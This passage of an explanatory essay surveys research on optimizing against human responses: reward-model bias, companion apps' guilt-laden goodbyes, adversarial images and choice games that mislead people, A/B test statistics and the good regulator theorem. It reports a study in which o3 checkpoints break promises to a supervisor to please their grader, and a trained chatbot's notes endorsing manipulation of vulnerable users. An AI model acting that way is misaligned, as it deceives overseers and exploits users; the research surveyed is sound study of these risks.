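The researchers then replaced the word "AI" with advertising for Nike or Coca-Cola, claims that one sex is superior, and statements about the model's own survival. This time they generated several answers to each request and kept the one the reward model scored highest, which raised the share of biased answers in every case. Even when bias was only weakly linked to quality, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share containing "AI" from 11.0% to 33.2%. With no link, the share didn't rise. Some reward models designed to resist this sort of error slowed the increase, but the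 answers also improved less.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. Flattery could plausibly become linked to quality in this way. If a chatbot's more helpful answers are also warmer, users who give a thumbs-up for the help will reward the warmth too, even if they would prefer to do without it. OpenAI hasn't published the data that would show whether this happened with GPT-4o.

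### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companies that sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners have a strong interest in long conversations, because they earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six apps.

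In the five ordinary commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

In a separate experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies based on the audit. After a plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. They stayed out of curiosity and didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more than the others did. Clingy or controlling replies also kept people talking, partly by making them angry.

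The audit doesn't show that optimization produced these replies. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies use such tactics to keep customers, but they recorded only what the apps wrote, not how anyone had trained or instructed them. A company could have told its chatbot to delay people who were trying to leave. Users write many of the characters on some apps, and may have made them possessive. A language model could also have learned clinging farewells from fiction. The absence of such replies from Flourish is consistent with all of these explanations and with training on engagement.

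However, an optimizer scored on messages could easily find the best of the six replies. The difference between the curiosity hook and the plain farewell is so large that testing each on about a dozen people would usually reveal it. Counting complaints as well wouldn't necessarily stop the optimizer from choosing the hook. In another experiment, people who read the hook were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it than people who read a neutral goodbye, although they found the hook more manipulative.

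### Learning what the grader rewards

Unlike the robot hand, a language model can have information about what judges it, because its training data describes how AI companies train and test their models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model can be hard to recognize, since it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

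The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believed. They had a language model write thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in two versions. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leaders want honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of a model on each version and gave both copies the same task. The difference in behaviour measures how far the model sides with the grader:

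gap = (rate of cheating if the grader favours it and the leaders oppose it) − (rate if the leaders favour it and the grader opposes it)

Stating only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a well-meaning model might infer that the company wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

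The trend also appeared in harmless matters such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. The late version sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, though the increase was small or uncertain on some sets. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied one training run and mostly short tasks, and that the fake documents may have changed more than the beliefs they were meant to change.

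The grader in these documents was an automated program, so the experiment doesn't show that training on users' ratings makes a chatbot reason about its users in the same way. The nearest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who let one of their trained chatbots write private notes before it answered. The notes often showed a willingness to manipulate vulnerable users, nearly always with the excuse that the manipulation was for the users' own good. The researchers had not trained the model on such notes. But what a model writes before an answer doesn't always reflect how it arrives at the answer, and the notes may be a justification for behaviour that the ratings had already made likely.

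## Images and choice tasks built to mislead people

Training a chatbot to please people requires ratings from people or from models that stand in for them. Researchers have also made images that mislead people by using software to search for changes that fooled image-recognition networks. They showed the images to people only after the search, to test whether the same changes affected them.

### How software makes an adversarial image

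An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and gives a probability to each label it has learned, such as "cat" or "dog". An adversarial image is one that somebody has designed to make a classifier choose a wrong label, usually by slightly changing an ordinary photo. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, describe the search as finding the altered image X′ that minimizes

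−log P(target label | X′)

where the largest change to any pixel value is ε. The expression gets smaller as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a change of 2 is very faint. The software calculates how the probability would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats.

In an invented example, a classifier calculates a "dog" score by multiplying each pixel value by either +0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Raising or lowering each value by 2, whichever increases the score, adds about 301 to the total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 1. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but many faint changes can add up in them too.

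The software can do this because it has access to the classifier's internals. Nobody has that access to a person's brain, so in these experiments the person is the black box, and the software attacks the classifier as a surrogate model. The method works only if the person and the surrogate share a weakness. Researchers had some reason to expect a shared weakness, since an image that fools one classifier often fools others, especially if the software has optimized it against several at once.

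### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues used ten classifiers as surrogates, each with an extra layer that blurs a picture away from the centre, as the eye does. They altered photos of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage so that the classifiers mistook each for the other in its pair. The changes, of up to 32 levels, were noticeable but too weak to change what an unhurried person would call the picture.

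The researchers showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to press one of two buttons. People made more mistakes with the altered photos than with the originals. The changes might simply have made the photos harder to see, so the researchers also tested each photo with its pattern of changes flipped upside down. A flipped pattern is just as strong but no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two classifiers, kept aside for testing, on fewer than 1.5% of images.

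The flipped patterns caused fewer mistakes in people too. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the original pattern than with the flipped one. Using what appears to be the same data, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimate that error rates differed by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

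In another control, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered so that classifiers would label it a dog, then choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the targeted label ("dog" in this example) more than half the time. A pattern that only degraded the picture would not have favoured one wrong answer over the other.

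People who had time to look identified most of the images correctly. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, and found error rates of 13.5% with the original patterns and 8.9% with the flipped ones. They acknowledge that changes this large may hide parts of the picture that people need, so some of the extra mistakes in the first experiment may not have come from a shared weakness.

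### Fainter changes and no time limit

To avoid that problem, Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of only 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two almost identical versions of one photo and chose the one that looked more like a named thing. In one experiment, one version of an omelette photo might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants sometimes had to pick the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one. Their answers changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the clearer picture.

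Even changes of 2 levels had an effect, with people choosing the version altered towards the named thing on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A classifier that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all sizes of change, people's choices shifted by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points in this and two similar experiments, each with nearly 400 participants.

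Finding such a weak effect by asking people would be very expensive. By a standard calculation, a test of one altered image would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52%. The software changes each image many times, but it gets its feedback from the surrogates instead of from people.

The small effect also depends on an unusual question. An omelette looks nothing like a cat, so the picture's real content doesn't help people answer, and a very weak influence can decide their choice. When participants had to name what a single altered image showed, they made few errors even with the strongest alteration. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that a weak influence could still be reliable across a large population, and suggest that someone could alter a politician's photo to make the person look more trustworthy. They tested only physical categories such as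 cats and bottles, so the experiments don't show whether that would work.

### Networks trained to resist attack

The effects are much larger when the surrogate is a "robust" network, one trained to correctly label adversarial images that software repeatedly makes against it during training. Only larger changes can fool the trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photos of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, birds and crabs. They showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and asked which of the nine animals it was.

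The largest changes in the main comparison were equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 20 levels, though the software could concentrate them in part of the picture. When the changes were designed with a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal, whereas random changes of that size don't stop people from recognizing an animal. When the software aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, as did blending in a little of a real photo of the target animal.

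It is debatable whether this fools anyone. If most people see a bird in an altered photo of a dog, the software may have drawn a faint but real picture of a bird. Elsayed and colleagues could reply that in their own study, unhurried viewers still saw the original object. That reply is less convincing for the study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found much the same disruption when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds. Their experiment is strong evidence that a surrogate can steer what people see, but weaker evidence that it finds illusions. Someone who took the altered image for an untouched photo would probably object whether it was an illusion or a faint picture of a bird.

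### How much people and networks have in common

In all three studies, the search used no responses from people. Its information about human vision came from networks trained to recognize photos that people had labelled. Veerabadran and colleagues think the networks can stand in for people because both are sensitive to the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Two very different network designs, one of them not modelled on the visual system, produced images that influenced people, so a close resemblance to the brain's wiring doesn't seem necessary.

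Researchers disagree about how far the similarity goes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. When the experiment offered only a few labels, participants could make an educated guess from a feature such as colour. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. This objection is weaker against the omelette experiment, in which both options came from the same photo and the same pair was used for opposite questions.

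The newest evidence shows large differences between people and even robust networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labelled a lion and the other a race car. The search was fully black-box, using only the classifiers' outputs. An image generator turned lists of numbers into pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 lists at a time for up to 500 rounds, moving towards those that caused the strongest disagreement.

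Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image. The four classifiers used in the search matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one classifier in each pair agreed with any given answer. The experiment could still show whether one classifier was closer to people than the others, and none was.

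A fairer measure of the gap comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A robust network is therefore a useful but unreliable surrogate for a person, and many of the errors a search finds in it will be specific to that network.

### Searching directly on a brain

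An experimenter who can get responses from the brain quickly enough doesn't need a surrogate. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that made particular neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys fire as fast as possible. Electrodes recorded from single neurons or small groups of them while the monkey looked at images on a screen.

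In each round of the search, the monkey saw 40 images for a tenth of a second each. The software kept the ten that produced the most firing and made 30 new ones by mixing and randomly changing the codes behind the more successful images. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds, or 10,000 showings, in one to three hours. The software scored images only by firing rate and had no model of what the neuron responded to.

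In 45 of 46 experiments on the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area, the images became significantly more effective at making neurons fire. In 24 of the 46, the best image produced significantly more firing than the best natural picture used for comparison. Few of the images looked like real things. For one neuron that responded strongly to photos of monkeys, the search repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish one with dark spots. For another, it produced something resembling a member of the animal-care staff in a protective mask.

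This is unusually direct evidence that blind search can find what makes neurons in the brain fire, but the search relied on a generator that had learned from more than a million photos what natural images are like. The search adjusted 4,096 numbers, which the generator turned into pictures. Ponce and colleagues chose this generator because a brain also learns from the real world and probably prefers images with similar statistics. The experiments measured firing, not what the monkeys saw or did, so they don't show that the images misled the animals.

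In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) later studied the same brain area but used a model to guide the search. They recorded monkeys' neurons on one day, fitted a network to the recordings overnight, and used it to design almost invisible changes to new photos for the next day. One recording site that produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for ordinary photos averaged 514 for the altered ones, while activity at neighbouring sites changed little. The measured effects were generally weaker than the model predicted. Unlike the search by Ponce and colleagues, this method needs a model of the particular neurons, but it can hide the influence in an ordinary photo.

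### An adversary trained on predicted choices

The same approach works on decisions. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a surrogate from people's choices in simple games:

1. People play the game under ordinary conditions, and a small neural network learns to predict each person's next choice from what has happened so far.
2. A second network, the adversary, controls part of the game and plays against the predictor. Reinforcement learning rewards it when the predictor behaves as the researchers want.
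3. The trained adversary plays against new people.

The researchers considered it unfeasible to train the adversary directly on people because people respond slowly and the training takes too many examples. For the first game, they tried training runs of 100,000 to 900,000 steps.

| Game | What the adversary controlled | People who supplied data for the predictor | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
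| Choosing between two squares | Which squares held a reward | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square, compared with 50% if people chose both equally |
| Pressing a key, except at a rare signal | When the rare signal appeared | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Investing money with a partner | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

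The first game uses the rules of a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person makes 100 choices between two squares and sees after each choice whether the chosen square held a reward. In Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, each reward was worth one cent. The adversary has to put exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't make people prefer the target square just by giving it more rewards.

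In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target square heavily at first and more sparingly once the player had settled on it. It put rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most went uncollected. Some players would try the other square once, find nothing and go back to the target. The adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after they left it.

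The adversary's success depended heavily on what the predictor had learned about people. It drew 76.4% of the predictor's choices to the target. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the standard algorithm that some of the simulated recommenders used. That adversary drew only 58.1% of the predictor's choices to the target, so a trick that works on one kind of learner may be of little use against another.

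In the key-pressing game, the adversary put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people could not prepare for a cluster. It received no information about how each player was doing. The effect was only about two extra errors in 350 trials, and the analysis excluded people who made 32 or more errors.

In each of the investment game's ten rounds, the person received 20 units and could send any part of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then much less, and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them. The researchers choose the score the adversary is trained on, so the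 method can serve a fair goal as well as a selfish one.

The predictor learned from records of people's choices, so it is at least an implicit model of their behaviour in that game, although nobody gave either network a theory of trust, habit or attention. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that such a predictor may fail when the adversary pushes people into situations absent from ordinary play. These games also have only a few moves and very small stakes, so a predictor that works in them may not work for decisions about jobs or loans.

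### A hand-written rule that did as well

The competition behind the two-square game is a useful comparison because its entrants could use any psychology they liked. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each playing against one algorithm. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that produced the largest bias. The entry was based on the theory that people are attracted to regular patterns. Its algorithm rewarded the target square at regular, slowly lengthening intervals as long as the player kept choosing it, and broke the pattern if the player switched.

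Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the same rate as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods were tested on different groups of people, but the learned adversary evidently had no large advantage over a method based on a good psychological idea. By contrast, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) found that an approach based on quantitative models of choice was the most successful in the task.

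It is also uncertain how much of the winning entry's effect came from the pattern. Like the learned adversary, the entry hid the other square's rewards by placing them when the player seemed committed to the target. Players who tried the other square often found nothing, so they had good reason to think it was worse. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that this probably strengthened the bias. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, a difference of about three cents.

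## How many human responses a blind search needs

Searches that mislead people have needed very different numbers of human responses. Upworthy's tests used more than half a billion views, while the software that altered images to mislead people used no human responses until it had finished. Much of the difference depends on how strongly the trick affects people, and most of the rest depends on who proposes the options and whether anything other than a live person can judge them.

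### Detecting a difference between two versions

Suppose a website shows each of two pages to n people, and a fraction p of them click. Each response is a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so chance alone makes the gap between the two click rates vary with a standard error of

SE = √(2p(1 − p)/n)

By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 SE, because two equally good pages would differ by that much in only 5% of tests. Analysts usually also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, d. For that, d has to be another 0.84 SE above the threshold, or 2.8 SE in all. Solving for n gives

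n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

people per arm. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give this derivation and warn against running tests that are too small. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people.

Upworthy never calculated how many views its tests needed, according to Matias and colleagues. Across the archive, 1.52% of views led to a click, and the average arm had about 3,570 views. By the sample-size rule, a test of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 percentage points or more, roughly half the click rate. Robertson and colleagues attribute a 2.3% relative gain in the click rate to one more negative word. That gain is 0.035 percentage points, and a single test would need about two million people per arm to detect it.

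Stronger tricks need far fewer. In this table, p is the average of the two rates.

| Change | Response rates compared | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| One more negative word in an Upworthy headline | 1.52% and 1.555% | 2,000,000 |
| A vague headline instead of one that mentions the cartoons | 0.66% and 1.10% | 7,200 |
| A pre-ticked box for weekly donations | 2.8% and 10.1% | 180 |
| A mild dark pattern | 11.3% and 25.8% | 115 |
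| An aggressive dark pattern | 11.3% and 41.9% | 33 |

A publisher that keeps whichever headline is leading needs less evidence. With 3,570 views each, the vague headline would beat the one about cartoons in roughly 98% of tests, but the difference would be statistically significant in only about half of them. The headline with the extra negative word would win only about 55% of the time.

Small tests also exaggerate how well the winner works, because an option often wins partly by luck. A marketing study based on 919 visits found that rounded shapes on a website raised clicks by 55%. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, repeated the comparison in three experiments with 1.9 to 2.9 million users each. They estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. A company that has run many tests can correct for some of this luck because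 it knows how large real effects usually are. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) wrote a practical guide to such corrections.

Robertson and colleagues could detect the effect of negative words because they combined 12,448 tests. In a single test, the standard error of the gap between two headlines is about 0.29 percentage points, eight times the effect of a negative word. Averaging many independent comparisons divides the standard error by the square root of their number. If every test had compared two headlines that differed by one negative word, the error would have fallen to 0.0026 percentage points, well under a tenth of the effect. Real headlines differ in many other ways, so the actual estimate was less precise.

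Upworthy's editors looked at one test at a time, which may be why they didn't write more negative headlines. Pooling tests also requires someone to decide what different headlines have in common, such as their number of negative words.

### Searching among many options

With more than two options, an algorithm can save trials by dropping the weak ones early. The number it needs to find the best one depends mainly on

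H = Σ 1/gap²

where an option's gap is how far its average score falls below the best, and the sum covers every option except the best. One rival that trails by 0.08 points adds as much to H as a hundred rivals that trail by 0.8.

Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, describe an earlier proof that every reliable method needs at least some fixed multiple of H × ln(1/δ) trials, where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. They also conjectured what the full cost would be. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, proved that, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible average number of trials is

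H × (ln(1/δ) + Ent)

Ent, the gap entropy, measures how widely the search effort is spread over gaps of different sizes. It is 0 if all the gaps are similar in size, and ln k if k different sizes contribute equally to H. The extra term represents the additional responses needed because the gap sizes aren't known in advance. The proof assumes scores follow a bell curve with variance 1, so for clicks H should be multiplied by roughly p(1 − p).

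An exploit doesn't have to be the best option, though. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (2017) studies searches for any option that scores above a threshold. Its lower bound on the number of samples depends on how far the top few options exceed the threshold, rather than on every option's gap. The search can still succeed only if its options include an exploit.

A page with 20 features that can each be on or off has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions. Showing each version to 3,570 people would take 3.7 billion views, seven times as many as all of Upworthy's tests. But if the features work independently, the site can set all 20 at random for each visitor. Every visit then provides evidence about every feature, so the whole experiment takes roughly as many people as one A/B test. *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014) similarly finds that when options share features, the number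 of trials needed in the worst case depends on the number of features and the gap between the best option and the next best.

A blind search needs many human responses when a trick works only if all 20 features are set in one particular way. Every other version scores the same, so the scores can't guide the search, and it can find the right version only by luck.

Real web pages seem to be somewhere in between. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes software that searches for page designs by testing them on live visitors. For a site that connects people with online courses, designers listed nine elements with two to nine alternatives each, which made 381,024 possible pages. The software started with 37 pages that each differed from the existing one in a single element. It then repeatedly discarded the weaker pages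 and combined or randomly altered the stronger ones.

In 60 days the software tested 111 pages in 599,008 visits, about 5,400 per page. A separate A/B test confirmed that the best page raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 43.5%. The page had a bright background and a white button with black text that stood out. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports that designers who worked with the software called it "the ugly widget generator" because it kept producing similar brash designs.

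Weak evidence was enough in each round because later rounds could correct mistakes. The result shows that a search can find a useful combination after testing 0.03% of the possibilities. However, it is only one success, reported by the company that sold the software, and a bright page is hardly manipulative.

### What makes a search cheaper

People who propose the options usually save a search the most work. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible headlines of 15 words, nearly all of them gibberish. An editor who drafts 25 headlines leaves only those 25 to test. Most expert ideas fail too, but far less often than random ones would. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected success rates as low as 8%, for Airbnb's search team. At a 10% success rate, a company needs about ten ideas for each real improvement. If its tests are so small that they detect only 20% of real improvements,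 more than half of its apparent successes will be false.

Large effects further reduce the number of responses needed. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that if most gains come from rare, very successful ideas, a company should test more ideas on fewer people each. Small tests can miss modest improvements, but they will detect large ones. In an earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), the same researchers estimated from about 1,505 experiments that Bing's results fit this pattern. Bing's average test used about 20 million people, which they considered more than necessary.

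Those experiments measured product improvements, and nobody knows whether exploits follow the same pattern. But the test doesn't distinguish improvements from exploits. The Bing bug that raised revenue per user by more than 30% would have stood out in a much smaller experiment.

A reward model reduces the number of human responses a search needs, because it generalizes to options that nobody has judged. In the research that produced the deceptive robot hand, OpenAI taught a simulated robot to backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, nearly all of it scored by the reward model alone.

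Surrogates can replace all live human responses during a search, as they did with the altered images. Training a surrogate still requires human responses, but any number of searches can reuse them.

### Bits of observation and bits of influence

Information theory offers another way to measure what a search needs. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a system's entropy is the number of bits of uncertainty about its state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that observes the system before acting. They prove that

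entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable blindly + I

where I is the number of bits that the observation provides about the system.

In the simplest example, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either reverse the state or leave it alone. Without observing the state, the controller can't make either one more likely. Observing it provides one bit of information, which is enough to always leave the system in state 0. But a controller that can reset the system to state 0 from either state doesn't need to observe it.

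A pre-ticked box is much like the reset button. It pushes every donor in the same direction, so a campaign can use it without knowing anything about the individual. Observation helps when the trick has to fit the person, for instance if guilt keeps one user talking and curiosity works on another. However, the theorem covers a single act of control. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and adaptation to future work. The limit therefore can't be applied directly to a search that learns over thousands of trials.

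Each view of a headline also provides very little information. If one of two Upworthy headlines is 2.3% better than the other, a single view provides about 1.5 millionths of a bit about which one it is. The information per view is approximately d²/(8p(1 − p) ln 2), where p is the average click rate and d is the difference between the two rates, so it is inversely proportional to the number of people needed for an A/B test. A choice between an obviously good backflip and an obviously bad one can provide nearly a whole bit, which helps to explain why 900 choices were enough.

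A few bits of observation can give a controller many bits of influence, if influence means the range of outcomes it can choose between. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, had asked whether this was possible. Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message but is locked with a random 50-bit password. A controller has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing the password, but once it has seen the password it can send any message, so 50 bits of observation unlock a million bits of influence. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measured how predictable a controller can make the outcome rather than how many outcomes it can choose from.

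The password is so powerful only because somebody had already built the channel and the lock. Searches on people can also rely on what a system has already learned or can learn without human responses. The robot learned how to move each joint by practising in the simulator, so the 900 comparisons didn't have to specify this. A language model has already learned from text how to flatter people, so ratings only have to make it do so more often. A search that uses few human responses can therefore still have a large effect.

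Finding the password without a hint would take about 10¹⁵ guesses. If each guess were an attempt to manipulate someone, many people would see the attempts fail.

### Failing in front of the target

Blind search may have a natural limit when it is run on live people. It has to try bad options to find good ones, and the people it tries them on see the failures. They might raise the alarm long before the search finds a trick that works.

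The argument is strongest for tricks that earn nothing until they are complete. Suppose a fraud has five steps, there are ten ways to carry out each step, and only one of the ten works. A target who meets a wrong step walks away. Random attempts succeed once in 100,000 tries, so if one failure in a thousand leads to a complaint, there will be about 100 complaints for each success. If the fraudster's score instead rises after every correct step, the search can solve the steps one at a time, with 50 variations at most. A target who can be approached only once, such as a particular head of government, is harder still, because the search can't practise on that person.

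In practice, people see failures without recognizing them. An Upworthy visitor saw one headline from each test, and a losing headline looked like any other dull headline. Microsoft now runs 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues (2026), and its users can't easily tell which ones they are in.

Successful manipulation attracts more attention, though sometimes late. Upworthy's co-founder apologized for the site's influence after more than two years of tests. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, but only after releasing it widely. These examples can't show how often people notice manipulation, because tricks that nobody noticed aren't on record.

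A blind search can also find a trick that works only once on each person, if it has enough people to try it on. The weekly donation box gradually stopped working on donors who had already fallen for it, but the campaigns had plenty of others.

Tricks that work on only a small minority are harder to find. An effect confined to 2% of visitors is 50 times smaller when averaged over everyone, so detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many people. A large website may still have enough visitors. If an option raised sign-ups by 50 percentage points among 2% of visitors and had no effect on the rest, a site where 5% of visitors usually sign up would need about 8,300 people per arm to detect the difference. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained avoided this dilution by targeting only the vulnerable users.

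The argument fails altogether when no person sees the failed attempts. The image software tested its failed images on classifiers, and nobody watched most of the robot's failed backflips. A company can also search its existing records for a threshold such as TikTok's 260 videos, without trying anything new on anyone.

Visible failures therefore protect people mainly against searches that have to learn by testing on their actual targets, and mainly when the failures are obvious enough to make people complain. The protection also depends on who receives the complaints, because each target sees only one or two failures and the company running the search may be the only one with a record of them all.

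## Whether optimizing against human responses amounts to modelling people

A company that tests options on people ends up with a record of what they responded to. Some theorists argue that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. If they are right, any successful optimization against people's responses produces a model of them, even if nobody intended to build one.

### The good regulator theorem

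The argument goes back to Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Their regulator chooses an action for each state of a system, and the state and action together determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter has to hit a pheasant whatever angle it flies in from. They count regulation as successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, making it as predictable as possible.

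Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Suppose a regulator's actions in one state sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. If it always chose whichever outcome was more common overall, outcomes would become more predictable, so it can't have been optimal. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest one uses only one action per state. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They add that nobody needs to build the model deliberately, as it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", which would describe a blind search well.

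But this is a very weak sense of "model". A website that showed every visitor a blank space instead of a headline would get no clicks. Because the outcome would be perfectly predictable and the website's response the same for every reader, the website would count as an optimal regulator and a model of its readers. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He also notes that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer.

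Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator first receives some data about the system, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which decision it has to make. He proves that the summary must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the system's possible states, given the data. The proof needs four conditions:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
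- it has to store information between receiving the data and deciding;
- it stores no more than it needs;
- the later decisions are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would change the best choice in at least one of them.

The last condition matters most, because how much the software must store about a person depends on the range of decisions it has to make. Suppose it can estimate from someone's clicks how likely they are to be a curious reader rather than a cautious one. If it only has to choose between a vague headline and a plain one, and the vague one is better whenever that probability is above 50%, it can store just the word "vague" or "plain". If it may also have to decide on offers that are worth making only above 60%, 75% or 90%, it has to store the estimate more precisely.

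A headline test informs only one decision, which is known in advance, so the software can delete everything except the winning headline afterwards. A platform that uses the same record of a user to rank posts, choose advertisements and time notifications comes closer to meeting Wentworth's conditions.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but the model it attributes to a regulator depends partly on an observer's interpretation. If an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states, an observer can consistently describe it as holding and updating beliefs. This description may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief never changes, and a pre-ticked donation box is much the same. A bandit algorithm is slightly more like a detective,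 whose beliefs change with every clue. Each click changes the algorithm's estimates, but these concern only the click rates of its own headlines.

### Agents that must contain a world model

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved stronger results by requiring more of the agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. The agent's regret is how far its performance falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low across a large enough range of changes, an observer can use the agent's decisions to reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what in the environment.

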